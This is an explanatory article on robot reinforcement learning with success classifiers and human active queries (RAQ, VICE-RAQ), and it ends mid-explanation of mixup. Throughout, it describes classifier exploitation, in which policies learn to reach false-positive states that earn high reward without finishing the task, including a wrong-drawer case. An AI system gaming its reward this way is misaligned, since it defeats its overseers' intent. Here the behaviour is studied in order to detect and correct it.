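# Asking a Person to Label the States a Robot's Success Classifier Rates Highly

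## Why would a robot ask about states it already believes are successes?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. For a robot that works from camera images, the reward often comes from a success classifier, a model that estimates the probability that the task is done from an observation, usually an image. These classifiers make errors, and a robot that trains against one tends to drift towards situations in which the classifier is wrong. One remedy is to show a person, during training, some of the images that the classifier scores highest and ask whether the task is really done. Singh, Yang and colleagues built a system of this kind at the University of California, Berkeley, for *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019). In one of its tasks, a robot arm had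 to push a mug onto a coaster from a random starting position.

### States, actions and rewards

The state is the situation at one moment. In the mug task the learner treats the current camera image as the state. An action is a small movement of the arm. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action for each state. After every action the robot reaches a new state and the learner receives a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines the return of a whole attempt as the discounted sum of its rewards:

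return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so only the reward defines the task. Nothing else in the procedure will correct a wrong reward.

A reward for pushing is easy to write in a simulator, because the program has every object's position. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gives one for a simulated arm that pushes a block: minus the distance from block to goal, minus 0.2 times the distance from block to arm. On a real table, the camera provides only pixels, so someone would have to build a vision system that finds the mug and the coaster before the formula could be used. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) mentions thermal cameras for tracking fluids and purpose-built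 vision for tracking objects, and notes that this work must be repeated for each new task.

Hand-written rewards can also leave out part of the task, even when the sensors work. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) wanted a five-fingered robot hand to lift a box full of metal bars without tilting it. They wrote a simple reward for reaching a certain total force at the fingertips. The robot learned to pick up the box but did not keep it in its original orientation, a requirement that is hard to express in terms of fingertip forces.

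### A reward from examples

A success classifier lets the user show the result instead of describing it. The user provides photos of the mug on the coaster in various ways, called goal examples, and images of failures, with the mug somewhere else. A neural network learns to tell the two sets apart, and for any new image it outputs p(success | state), a number between 0 and 1. A naive classifier is one trained this way once, before reinforcement learning begins, and then left unchanged.

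Robot laboratories still use success classifiers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains one classifier per task offline and gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) does much the same for industrial assembly, giving a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. Both systems can work with an all-or-nothing reward because a person also gives demonstrations and takes over the arm when it goes wrong.

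Without that help, a reward of 0 or 1 leaves a beginner stuck. A robot that has never got the mug onto the coaster scores 0 for a push in the right direction and 0 for waving its arm in the air. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the classifier's output instead:

reward(state) = log p(success | state)

This reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success and negative otherwise. Probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.5 give rewards of about −9.2, −4.6 and −0.7. Images rated 0.0001 and 0.01 both show plain failures, but their rewards differ by 4.6, as much as those for 0.01 and 1. If the classifier gives slightly higher probabilities to images in which the mug is nearer the coaster, the policy earns more reward for moving the mug closer, long before its first success.

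The logarithm also has a derivation. Fu and colleagues treat success as an event that may or may not occur at each time step. Adding up log-probabilities over an attempt gives the logarithm of their product:

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T = log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

The product is the probability that the event occurs at every step. A policy that maximises the sum therefore tries to make success likely as early as possible and to keep it so. (They derive a different rule for an event that has to happen only once.)

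In their simulations, learned probabilities sometimes guided the policy better than a correct 0-or-1 signal. A simulated arm pushing a cylinder finished 0.09 from its goal with learned probabilities and 0.17 with the correct signal. For a four-legged "ant" crawling to a target, the distances were 0.64 and 1.61. In a small maze, the correct signal worked better, with a distance of 0.11 against 0.20. The good results with learned probabilities came from VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier while the policy learns. With a naive classifier, the ant started 3 metres from its goal and finished at an average distance of 2.71, so it made very little progress.

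The slope also does not always exist. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) shows a maze in which a tightly fitted classifier sharply separates the goal examples from everything else. It gives practically zero probability to every place the agent has visited, so the agent gets no sense of direction. Engineers can soften the classifier, for instance with mixup, which trains it on blends of two images and their labels. According to Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), the softened classifier may then give high rewards to places that are close to the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall, and the agent may settle there. Log-probabilities help when states that look more like success are also nearer to it. Pushing a mug across an open table meets that condition fairly well.

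### False positives

A false positive is a state that the classifier scores as a success although the task is not done. A few false positives do far more damage in reinforcement learning than in a program that sorts photographs, because the policy trains to reach whatever states score highly. The policy then earns high reward by reaching false positives instead of doing the task, which is called classifier exploitation.

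Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. During training, the arm reached an unusual pose, and the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 although the object was not on the marker. No failure image in the training set had shown the arm in such a pose.

Early in training, the robot moves more or less at random and passes through many poses that no labelled image covers. The labels don't constrain the classifier's output for these poses, so some will score well by accident. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to them more likely. The robot returns to them more often, tries small variations, and keeps the ones that score higher. Once the classifier's output reaches 1.0, the log-probability reward is 0, its maximum. Putting the object on the marker could not earn more, so the reward does not steer the policy away from the pose it has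 found.

If the classifier instead gives a low score to a real success, the policy misses reward it should have received and may learn slowly or not at all, but the error does not lead it to visit that state more often.

A user could try to prevent exploitation by collecting better failure images beforehand, but Singh objects that the set would have to cover every part of the space the robot might visit. Practitioners do this to some extent. Luo and colleagues record extra examples of images that their classifier gets wrong. Johannsmeier and Narang collect about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images and deliberately include near misses among the negatives. This deals with failures a person can foresee, such as a connector that sits just short of its socket, but few people would think to photograph the peculiar pose.

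Larger models have not solved the problem. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million recordings of robots and people. One of its outputs is a probability of success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used that probability to fine-tune a policy to open the middle one of several drawers. In simulation, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the same training used the simulator's own record of task completion instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real Franka arm, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, and the policies trained on the learned reward did so in 24.2%.

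Their explanation shows how little a false positive needs in order to spread. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving far from where it started. Under such a penalty, the best policy has a simple form:

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 15 open the right drawer and 15 open the wrong one, all scoring 0.8, while the other 70 do little and score 0.2. With β = 0.5, right-drawer and wrong-drawer attempts each rise to about 29 in 100, and the rest become less common. A false positive only has to outscore the ordinary failures it replaces, not a real success, and almost anything that resembles progress will do that.

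Testing the classifier on a collection of recorded attempts may not reveal the fault. In the drawer task, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which looks respectable. The figure was only 54% when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer attempts, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because it included many failures in which the robot achieved nothing.

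### Between labelling everything and labelling nothing

A person could watch the robot and mark every state as success or failure, but as Singh points out, that amounts to supplying the reward by hand. A robot that takes ten commands a second, the rate in PAKT, passes through 36,000 states in an hour. The *Survey* adds that the learner would need each answer immediately and would sit idle until it came. If the person instead labels nothing after training begins, the classifier keeps its errors, and the policy learns to reach states that the classifier wrongly rates as successes.

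Active queries are a middle option, in which the learning system picks states during training and requests labels for them. The value of the labels depends on which states it picks. Most of the 36,000 images will show a mug that is nowhere near the coaster, and the classifier will already score them low, so a person's "no" to one of these adds almost no information. A false positive, by definition, has a high score. If the classifier rates 200 of the images as probable successes, all of its false positives are among those 200, and the policy is learning to visit more states like them.

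The robot asks about states that its classifier already counts as successes because a "no" supplies a failure example exactly where the policy was heading, without anyone having to imagine that failure beforehand. A "yes" supplies another picture of the finished task. Singh and colleagues built reinforcement learning with active queries (RAQ) on this choice, and it needs only a few dozen answers per task. However, querying only high-scoring states will never turn up a real success that the classifier scores low.

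### What kind of answer

In RAQ, the robot asks a person whether an image shows the finished task, and the person answers yes or no. The *Survey* classifies such answers as "critique", meaning explicit judgements of a single instance of behaviour.

Daniel and colleagues asked an expert to watch a grasp and rate it on a scale from −1000 to 1000. A score can carry more information than a yes or no, because it separates a poor grasp from a mediocre one. They cite a review of psychological experiments in which people could reliably convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus, compared with one bit for a two-way choice. But scores are noisy, because people do not rate the same grasp the same way each time. Daniel and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model of the reward that includes the rater's error, and asked for a rating only where the model was unsure. In the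 two trials without a hardware fault, the robot learned to grasp the box with six ratings in one and twelve in the other.

A comparison shows the person two pieces of behaviour and asks which is better. The usual model of the answer, named after Bradley and Terry, is:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two behaviours. According to the *Survey*, people find comparisons easier to give than ratings and give them more consistently, though each one conveys little. Comparisons alone also can't establish how high a return must be to count as success, which a success classifier needs, because the formula uses only the difference between the returns, and adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. For example, a person would prefer a push that left the mug five centimetres short of the coaster to one that left it twenty centimetres short,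 even though both failed.

A yes-or-no label, by contrast, marks both pushes as failures even though one is better, so any sense of progress has to come from how the classifier generalises between images. But the label is exactly what the classifier is trained to predict, so it can go straight into the training set without a model of the rater. The person still has to decide where success begins. A mug with its rim over the edge of the coaster could pass or fail, and if the person passes it in the morning and fails it in the afternoon, the classifier will learn a blurred boundary.

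## How does reinforcement learning with active queries work, step by step?

RAQ keeps two collections of data. The labelled set D holds images together with a person's verdict, success or failure, and trains the classifier. The replay buffer R holds every step the robot has taken, without verdicts, and trains the policy. Singh and colleagues set the procedure out as a loop:

1. Train the success classifier on an initial set D.
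2. Let the robot act for a number of time steps and store each step in R.
3. Draw batches from R, compute their rewards with the current classifier, and update the policy.
4. At a fixed interval, take the highest-scoring state since the last query and ask a person whether it is a success.
5. Add the state and the answer to D, and fine-tune the classifier.
6. Go back to step 2, until the policy stops improving or the budget of time steps or questions runs out.

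Each query copies one image from R to D. After the start, no other human information enters the loop.

### The initial labels

Singh and colleagues supplied the first classifier with 80 success images for each real-robot task and 10 for each simulated one. A person can also label successes and failures while recording them. For example, Johannsmeier and Narang have a user steer the arm remotely and hold down a button while the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button up count as failures. RAQ can start from a smaller set than their classifier, which stays fixed after this step, because RAQ keeps collecting labels.

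The classifier is a small neural network with two layers of image filters followed by two ordinary layers of 256 units. On the real arm, its input is colour images of 84 by 84 pixels.

### Collecting experience with soft actor-critic

To train the policy, Singh and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a general-purpose algorithm, with its default settings. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe its two parts. The actor is the policy. For each image it outputs a bell curve over possible arm movements, and the robot draws its next movement from that curve. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Training moves the critic's estimate towards a target:

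target = r(s) + γ × [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability the policy gives to that action. The term with α is a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which keeps the robot trying different movements. The algorithm then shifts the actor towards actions with high Q. In each state, the ideal actor chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).

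The classifier directly affects this target only through the reward r(s), so a change in the classifier can change the robot's behavior only after it changes the critic's estimates.

Soft actor-critic is an off-policy algorithm, so it can learn from steps taken by earlier versions of the policy. On-policy algorithms need fresh experience for almost every update, which is rarely practical to collect on a physical robot. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the method, reports that it needs substantially less experience than DDPG, an earlier off-policy algorithm. In the mug-pushing experiment, the robot took only 6,200 steps in about 90 minutes. Each update uses a batch of 256 stored steps, so with one update per time step, the average stored step is used in about 256 updates. If that step's reward were incorrect, each of those updates would train the critic on the error.

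### Why rewards wait until a batch is drawn

Standard soft actor-critic obtains a reward after each action and stores it in the replay buffer with the state, action and next state. RAQ stores transitions without the reward and computes the log-probability reward each time it draws a batch, using the current classifier.

Suppose the robot has spent half an hour returning to a pose that the classifier wrongly scores as a success, and a person then rejects an image of it. If rewards were stored, hundreds of entries in the buffer would still have a reward close to 0, the maximum, and the critic would keep learning a high value for the pose. In RAQ, those entries get the lower reward the next time they are sampled in a batch. A single answer can correct the rewards for all the stored experience that the classifier treats as similar, without the robot visiting the pose again.

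Experiments with other kinds of feedback support this choice. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) also trains with soft actor-critic, but learns the reward from comparisons between short clips. It relabels the whole buffer after every change to the reward model, which significantly improved performance on a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 comparisons. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts with a buffer of poor behaviour labelled with zero reward. A simulated walker did better when the latest reward model replaced those zeros than when they stayed fixed. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that one batch from a buffer of 5,000 episodes can mix many inconsistent objectives when the reward changes. None of these tests used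 a success classifier on a real robot, but stale rewards would do the same harm there.

Relabelling the whole buffer takes computation, which *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts as the approach's main limitation. RAQ avoids this sweep but doesn't necessarily compute less. With one update per time step and a query every 250 steps, it evaluates the classifier on 64,000 images between queries, whereas a sweep through the mug-pushing buffer would cover at most 6,200. RAQ is simpler, though, because its buffer contains no rewards that could go out of date. The extra work per batch is also modest, because the policy and critic are networks of the same design and have to process the batch anyway.

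*EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also updates a success classifier while a real robot trains, but unlike RAQ, it leaves stored rewards unchanged so that the critic has a stable history to learn from. When RAQ's classifier changes, the critic's targets can shift across the whole buffer, making its old estimates wrong all at once. But in *EvoHIL*, a false success recorded before a correction still counts as a success for as long as it stays in the buffer. RAQ's choice is better if the main worry is that the policy has already found a false positive.

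### Choosing the image and using the answer

When a query falls due, RAQ picks the time step

k = argmax over t of log p(y = 1 | s_t), for all t since the last query

Here y = 1 stands for success, and "argmax" means the value of t at which the expression is largest. Since the logarithm rises whenever the probability does, s_k is simply the state with the highest predicted probability of success. The same expression is the reward, so the person always sees the best-rewarded state of the interval. (The paper's introduction describes the queries as based on uncertainty, but the procedure uses the highest score, which worked better in practice.)

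Limiting the search to states reached since the last query prevents the same stored image from being selected twice, but it also gives each state only one chance to be selected. If an interval contains two false positives, the person sees the higher-scoring one and won't be asked about the other unless the robot reaches a similar state again.

The user sets the interval between questions before training, based on how long training is expected to take and how many questions someone is willing to answer. Singh and colleagues chose 250 time steps, or roughly three and a half minutes, for the mug task. Their released code lets users change the interval, and the sample command for a simulated door sets it to one question every ten rounds of training.

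The person answers yes or no, and the image joins D with the label 1 or 0. Fine-tuning then starts from the classifier's existing weights and reduces the total error on all the labelled images:

total loss = sum over n of L(g(s_n), y_n)

Here g is the classifier and L measures its error on one image. L is commonly cross-entropy, which is −log p for a success and −log(1 − p) for a failure. In simulation, ten updates per 1,000 time steps, with a batch of 256 images for each update, worked well for almost every combination of task and method.

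### An example with three states

Suppose the classifier gives high or middling scores to three states during one interval of the mug task. In the first, the arm is in an odd pose and the mug is far from the coaster, but the score is 0.97. In the second, the mug is on the coaster, and the score is 0.90. In the third, the arm blocks the camera's view of the coaster, and the score is 0.50.

The rule selects the odd pose, and the person answers no. Suppose retraining lowers the pose's score to 0.20 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

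| State | Score before | Reward before | Score after | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd pose (false positive) | 0.97 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Mug on coaster (success) | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Blocked view (unclear) | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Before the person answered, the odd pose earned about 0.07 more reward per time step than the finished task. Now it earns 1.50 less than the finished task, and less even than the blocked view, which nobody has labelled.

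A gap of 0.07 can have a large effect because the robot collects the reward at every step. In a simplified example, the robot chooses one of the three states, reaches it at once and stays there for ten steps, with no discounting and with α = 1, as in the objective Singh and colleagues write down. Staying in a state with score p then brings a return of 10 log p, so the ideal policy chooses each state with probability proportional to exp(10 log p) = p¹⁰. Before the answer, it would choose the odd pose 68% of the time and the finished task 32%. After the answer, it would choose the finished task more than 99% of the time. If the robot stayed for only one step, the share of the finished task would rise from 38% to 56%.

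The reward for the finished task has not changed. The policy moves towards the finished task because the odd pose is no longer more attractive. If the person had instead seen the mug on the coaster and said yes, and this had raised that state's score to 0.99, the ten-step policy would still choose the odd pose about 45% of the time.

On a real robot the shift takes longer, because the critic's estimate for the movements that lead to the odd pose is still high and falls only as the critic trains on batches with the new reward. The stored attempt that ended with the mug on the coaster helps, because training on it again raises the critic's estimates for the movements that now lead to the better return.

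### The forerunner: asking for scores

Daniel and colleagues ran a similar loop on a real robot hand in 2014, in which a person answered each query with a numerical score. Their reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a reward μ(o) for each new outcome o, with a standard deviation σ(o) that grows as the outcome gets further from those a person has already rated. The model's input was fingertip forces instead of images.

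After each round of 15 grasps, the system nominated one of the outcomes it had observed. On the real hand, it nominated the one with the highest probability of improvement:

PI(o) = Φ((μ(o) − best − ξ) / σ(o))

Here "best" is the reward of the best outcome rated so far, ξ is a margin chosen by the user, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Like RAQ's rule, this formula favours outcomes with a high predicted reward. But an outcome with a predicted reward below the best can still be nominated if the prediction is uncertain enough. Of the four formulas that Daniel and colleagues tried in a simulated reaching task, this one needed the fewest questions but had the lowest final performance.

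The system stopped asking questions for that round if the nominated outcome already had a rating, or if σ was small compared with the noise in the person's scores. Otherwise, the robot repeated the grasp, the person rated it, and the system updated the model and nominated again. In simulation, raising the required ratio of σ to noise from 1.3 to 1.5 roughly halved the number of questions but moderately reduced performance.

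The number of questions could therefore vary with how many were needed. In one of the three grasping trials, a joint in the robot's thumb failed and the grasps it had learned stopped working. Its search for a different grasp produced new kinds of outcomes, and the total rose to 27 questions, more than twice as many as in either of the other trials. RAQ asks questions at the same rate whether the robot is repeating itself or has just found a new kind of failure that the classifier rates as success. However, RAQ learns from raw images, so nobody has to decide first which measurements matter.

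### Where the loop can break

RAQ has no checks like those Daniel and colleagues used to avoid asking about familiar outcomes. Once the robot can hold the mug on the coaster, the highest-scoring state in each interval may look almost the same as the previous one. If so, the person answers yes again and the classifier learns very little.

The person may also be asked again about a state they have already rejected. If fine-tuning lowers the odd pose's score from 0.97 to only 0.93, the pose still scores higher than the finished task's 0.90. The policy will keep returning to the pose, and the next question will probably show it again. Another "no" adds weight to the correction, but the policy will have trained on the wrong reward for another interval.

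The correction can be this weak because the new label is one among many. Suppose D contains 200 images before the query. If the new image is scored 0.97 and labelled a failure, its cross-entropy loss is at first −log 0.03, or about 3.5, as much as that of 115 correctly labelled successes scored 0.97 combined. But ten batches of 256 images, drawn evenly, include the new image only about 13 times. Training on the images of real successes also raises its score again where they resemble it, for example in the background or the position of the mug. Mixup, which Singh and colleagues used to smooth the classifier by blending training images, may weaken the correction further. They found that it helped greatly in simulated door opening and picking but hurt slightly in pushing.

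Training harder on the new image may instead make the classifier score real successes too low when they look like that image. To guard against such abrupt changes, Zhang and colleagues add randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the confirmed successes and draw five provisional failures for every success. They also accept an updated classifier only if its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, exceeds 0.92 on labels held back from training. Even then, the classifier in use moves only a tenth of the way towards the updated one. These measures also slow down correct changes to the classifier.

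Even a complete correction covers only the states that the classifier treats as similar to the rejected one. Suppose a pose the robot has not yet tried scores 0.95. Its reward of −0.05 is still higher than the −0.11 for the finished task. Once the rejected state stops earning a high reward, the policy will try other movements, partly because of the bonus for unpredictability, and it may find this pose. Fine-tuning can also create false positives, since it changes weights that affect the score of every image. If the new pose has the highest score in its interval, the next query will show it to the person. But with one query per interval, the person can reject at most one false positive every 250 steps.

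A false positive that scores below the real successes is harder to catch. As in the drawer task, it can spread as long as it outscores the outcomes it replaces. Luo and colleagues also used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements in a simulated stacking task would lead the policy to stack the wrong cube. Training on a fixed reward model raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but did not increase them in the other two. In the mug task, a false positive scored 0.85 could likewise spread by replacing plain failures, even while the finished task scores 0.90. If the robot finishes the task at least once in every interval, the person will see the mug on the coaster each time, answer yes, and never be asked to label the 0.85 state.

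## What do the answers do when every visited state already counts as a failure?

RAQ relies on a person to reject false positives one at a time. Variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't need a person to identify failures, because the user supplies goal examples and the classifier treats every state the policy visits as a failure. Singh and colleagues later added active queries to VICE and called the combination VICE-RAQ. The person's answers have a different effect in VICE-RAQ, because any image the person might reject is already a failure in the classifier's training data.

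### How VICE trains the classifier

Training alternates between the classifier and the policy. As Singh describes it, both start with random weights. The learner first holds the classifier fixed and updates the policy to earn more reward. It then trains the classifier to tell the goal examples from states the policy has visited. The cycle repeats until the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

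Suppose the classifier gives a high score to the odd pose in the mug task. The policy moves towards that pose, and each visit adds more images of it to the failure set. Because no goal example looks like it, the next round of training lowers its score. In the simulated pushing task, a policy trained with a naive classifier, which had learned from goal examples and the states of a randomly moving arm, left the cylinder 0.25 from its goal, compared with 0.09 for VICE.

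The alternation resembles the training of generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing artificial images. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained one network to produce images and another, the discriminator, to tell them from real ones. They also worked out the best possible discriminator. Suppose a state makes up a share p_goal of the goal examples and a share p_policy of the visited states, and training gives both sets equal weight. The best score D for that state maximises

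p_goal × log D + p_policy × log(1 − D)

and the maximum lies at

D = p_goal / (p_goal + p_policy)

The odd pose never appears among the goal examples, so an optimal classifier scores it 0. But the score of a real success also falls as the policy reaches it more often. If the policy's states eventually have exactly the same distribution as the goal examples, D is 1/2 for all of them, so the score can no longer be used to rank them.

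VICE uses a formula that also takes the action into account:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here f is the network's output, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The learner can compute π exactly, so the network does not have to estimate it. Suppose exp f is 0.1 for some action. If the policy chooses that action 10% of the time, D is 0.5. If the policy comes to choose it 90% of the time, D falls to 0.1, but f does not have to change. Fu and colleagues use this reward:

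log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Like the target in soft actor-critic, it consists of a reward (here f) and a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, with α = 1.

The idea of giving the discriminator the policy's probabilities comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that one form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to an adversarial network with such a discriminator. VICE adapts the method that Fu, Luo and Levine developed in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), but it needs only examples of the outcome instead of an expert's demonstrations of the whole task.

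The formula corrects for how often the policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their failure examples are biased for this reason. A success's score can therefore fall simply because the robot achieves it often.

### Two changes for a real robot

The original VICE needed far too much experience for a physical arm. For the cylinder task, Fu and colleagues trained for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps each. Those ten million steps would take about 100 days at the pace of the mug experiment. Their classifier also needed 10,000 success states for that task.

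Singh and colleagues switched to soft actor-critic and drew the classifier's failure examples from the replay buffer instead of from the current policy alone. The buffer mixes states from every policy the robot has followed since training began, so it does not match the distribution that the theory calls for. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, had already made the same substitution in imitation learning. In principle, each stored example needs a weight:

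weight = probability under the current policy / probability in the buffer

These probabilities are hard to estimate, and the weights can make training erratic. Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out and found that the method still worked well. It needed, on average, about a tenth as much interaction as earlier methods.

For VICE, the mismatch has some advantages. If the failure set held only the current policy's states, the odd pose would drop out of it once the robot stopped going there, and the pose's score could rise again. The buffer keeps the old images. It also makes the scores of real successes fall more slowly. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in 600 of the last 1,000 steps of the mug task, and in none of the 5,200 steps before. Successes make up 60% of the current policy's states but slightly less than 10% of the buffer. If all the goal examples show this outcome, its best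 score under the simple formula is 0.63 when the current policy's states are the failures, and 0.91 when the buffer's states are.

In the other change, Singh and colleagues sample an action from the current policy for each goal example. They need one because the VICE discriminator takes both a state and an action as input, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster comes with no action. If they had attached the same dummy action to every photograph, the classifier could have recognised the goal examples by that action alone.

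### What "yes" and "no" change

VICE-RAQ keeps RAQ's loop, including the rule of asking about the highest-scoring state, but trains the classifier differently. At the start, the user supplies only goal examples. Throughout training, the classifier is trained on goal examples as successes and states from the buffer as failures. If the person answers yes to a query, VICE-RAQ adds the image to the goal examples, and if the person answers no, nothing changes.

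In VICE-RAQ, Singh and colleagues discard a "no" because the buffer already supplies the image as a failure. If the person rejects the first 20 images, the classifier ends up the same as if nobody had asked. Those 20 answers would be the main defence against classifier exploitation in RAQ, but VICE-RAQ constantly gives the classifier failure examples from the buffer. Suppose the odd pose accounts for 200 of 6,200 stored states and each batch contains 128 failures. About four of those failures will show the pose, whether or not anyone has rejected it.

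Only a "yes" can add a state to the successes after the classifier has been trained to treat it as a failure. The image also stays in the buffer, so the classifier now trains on it with both labels. The success label has much more weight, because the image is one of 81 goal examples, if the user supplied 80, and one of perhaps 6,200 stored states. For that image alone, the formula gives a best score of 0.99. Similar stored states that nobody has confirmed matter much more than the image's own failure label, because there may be hundreds of them.

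The queries therefore remove false positives in RAQ, whereas in VICE-RAQ they help keep the classifier from learning to reject real successes. Before the robot's first success, VICE-RAQ gains nothing from asking, because every honest answer is "no" and the states already count as failures. Once the robot succeeds regularly, more of its successes enter the buffer as failures, and each "yes" partly offsets this.

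### A bookshelf with two slots

In one of the real-robot tasks, the arm had to insert a book into any empty slot on a shelf. The user supplied 80 goal examples and answered 75 queries. According to Singh, the robot learned to use different slots depending on where the book started, and usually chose the nearest.

Suppose the shelf has two open slots and only 10% of the goal examples show a book in the left one. Suppose also that the left slot appears in 30% of the buffer and the right slot in 10%, with the book not yet on the shelf in the other 60%. If confirmed queries raise the left slot's share of the goal examples from 10% to 30%, the simple formula, with p_buffer in place of p_policy, gives these scores:

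| Outcome | Share of buffer | Share of goal examples before | Score before | Share of goal examples after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book in left slot | 30% | 10% | 0.25 | 30% | 0.50 |
| Book in right slot | 10% | 90% | 0.90 | 70% | 0.88 |
| Book not on shelf | 60% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Both slots complete the task, but before the queries the left one scores far lower because the user happened to photograph it less and the robot used it more. The policy can therefore raise its score by carrying the book past the left slot to the right one. By Goodfellow and colleagues' result, the policy and classifier reach equilibrium only when the policy's states match the goal examples, which here would mean using the left slot 10% of the time, a proportion the user never intended.

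Of 80 goal examples, 8 would show the left slot. If the person confirmed 23 more images of it, its share would rise to 31 of 103, or about 30%. The budget of 75 questions allows this if enough of them show the left slot. If the robot uses both slots in the same interval, the person will see the right one because it has the higher score. If the person confirmed 23 images of the right slot instead, the left slot's share would fall to 8% and its score to 0.21.

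The calculation simplifies the method's formula by leaving out π(a | s), treats all images of a slot as one state, and assumes the classifier reaches its best possible scores. As the robot uses the left slot more, that slot's share of the buffer will grow, and its score will fall again unless enough further answers offset the growth.

### Evidence that mislabelled successes do harm

An experiment in a simulated grid world isolates the problem that a "yes" addresses. In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) trained agents to follow written instructions such as "go to the yellow key". The reward came from a discriminator trained to tell expert demonstrations from the agent's attempts. In a second version, they used the simulator's record of success to remove every successful attempt from the discriminator's set of failures, and changed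 nothing else.

With the smallest sets of demonstrations, the agent's success rate rose from 52.3% to 99.5% at going to a named object, from 60.4% to 98.2% at picking up an object at a given location, and from 26.9% to 66.7% at putting one object next to another. With 64 times as many demonstrations, the original version already reached between 94.9% and 98.7%, so there was little left to gain. The mislabelled successes did the most harm when there were few examples of success, and VICE-RAQ also has few.

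Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, explain that when successes appear among both the positive and the negative examples, a discriminator has to find some other difference between the two sets, such as lighting. If the user photographed the shelf in the morning and the robot trains in the afternoon, the classifier can score a correctly shelved book low because of the light. An image that the user confirms as a success comes from the robot's own run, so it makes the light a less reliable clue.

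The grid-world experiment probably overstates what a few dozen answers can do. The simulator checked every attempt, but a person using VICE-RAQ checks only one image per interval. Żołna and colleagues also removed the successes from the failure set, whereas VICE-RAQ leaves them there and adds a copy to the success set. Even their smallest set for the first task contained about 2,000 demonstrations.

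Some methods try to solve the problem without a person. Żołna and colleagues describe an earlier system, AGILE, that leaves the highest-scoring states out of the failure set. This protects real successes, but it would protect the odd pose just as well. Xu and Denil treat the robot's experience as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share η of the buffer consists of successes, they estimate the classifier's loss on the real failures as follows:

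loss on failures × (1 − η) = loss on buffer − η × loss on goal examples

Both losses on the right treat the images as failures. Subtracting the second removes the expected contribution of the successes hidden in the buffer. The method beat a strong adversarial baseline by a large margin on robotic manipulation tasks with camera input.

The subtraction relies on the goal examples being a fair sample of the robot's own successes. Under this loss, the best score for a state is η × p_goal / p_buffer, capped at 1. In the bookshelf example η is 0.4, so before any queries the left slot would score only 0.13, while the right slot would score 1. If the goal examples had shown the slots in the same proportions as the buffer, both would have scored 1. The mix of goal examples is a fixed input to the formula, but a person can correct it by confirming images of the left slot.

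### Smoothing the classifier with mixup

VICE also labels near misses as failures. A book halfway into a slot gets the same label as a book still in the air, so a tightly fitted classifier can score both near 0. Li and colleagues describe this problem in a maze and compare it to a known one in generative adversarial networks, where a perfect discriminator gives the generator nothing to learn from.

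Singh and colleagues use mixup to make the transition between failure and success more gradual. *mixup* (2017), which introduced the technique, defines the blends as follows:

blended image = λ × image₁ + (1 − λ) × image₂

blended label = λ × label₁ + (1 − λ) × label₂

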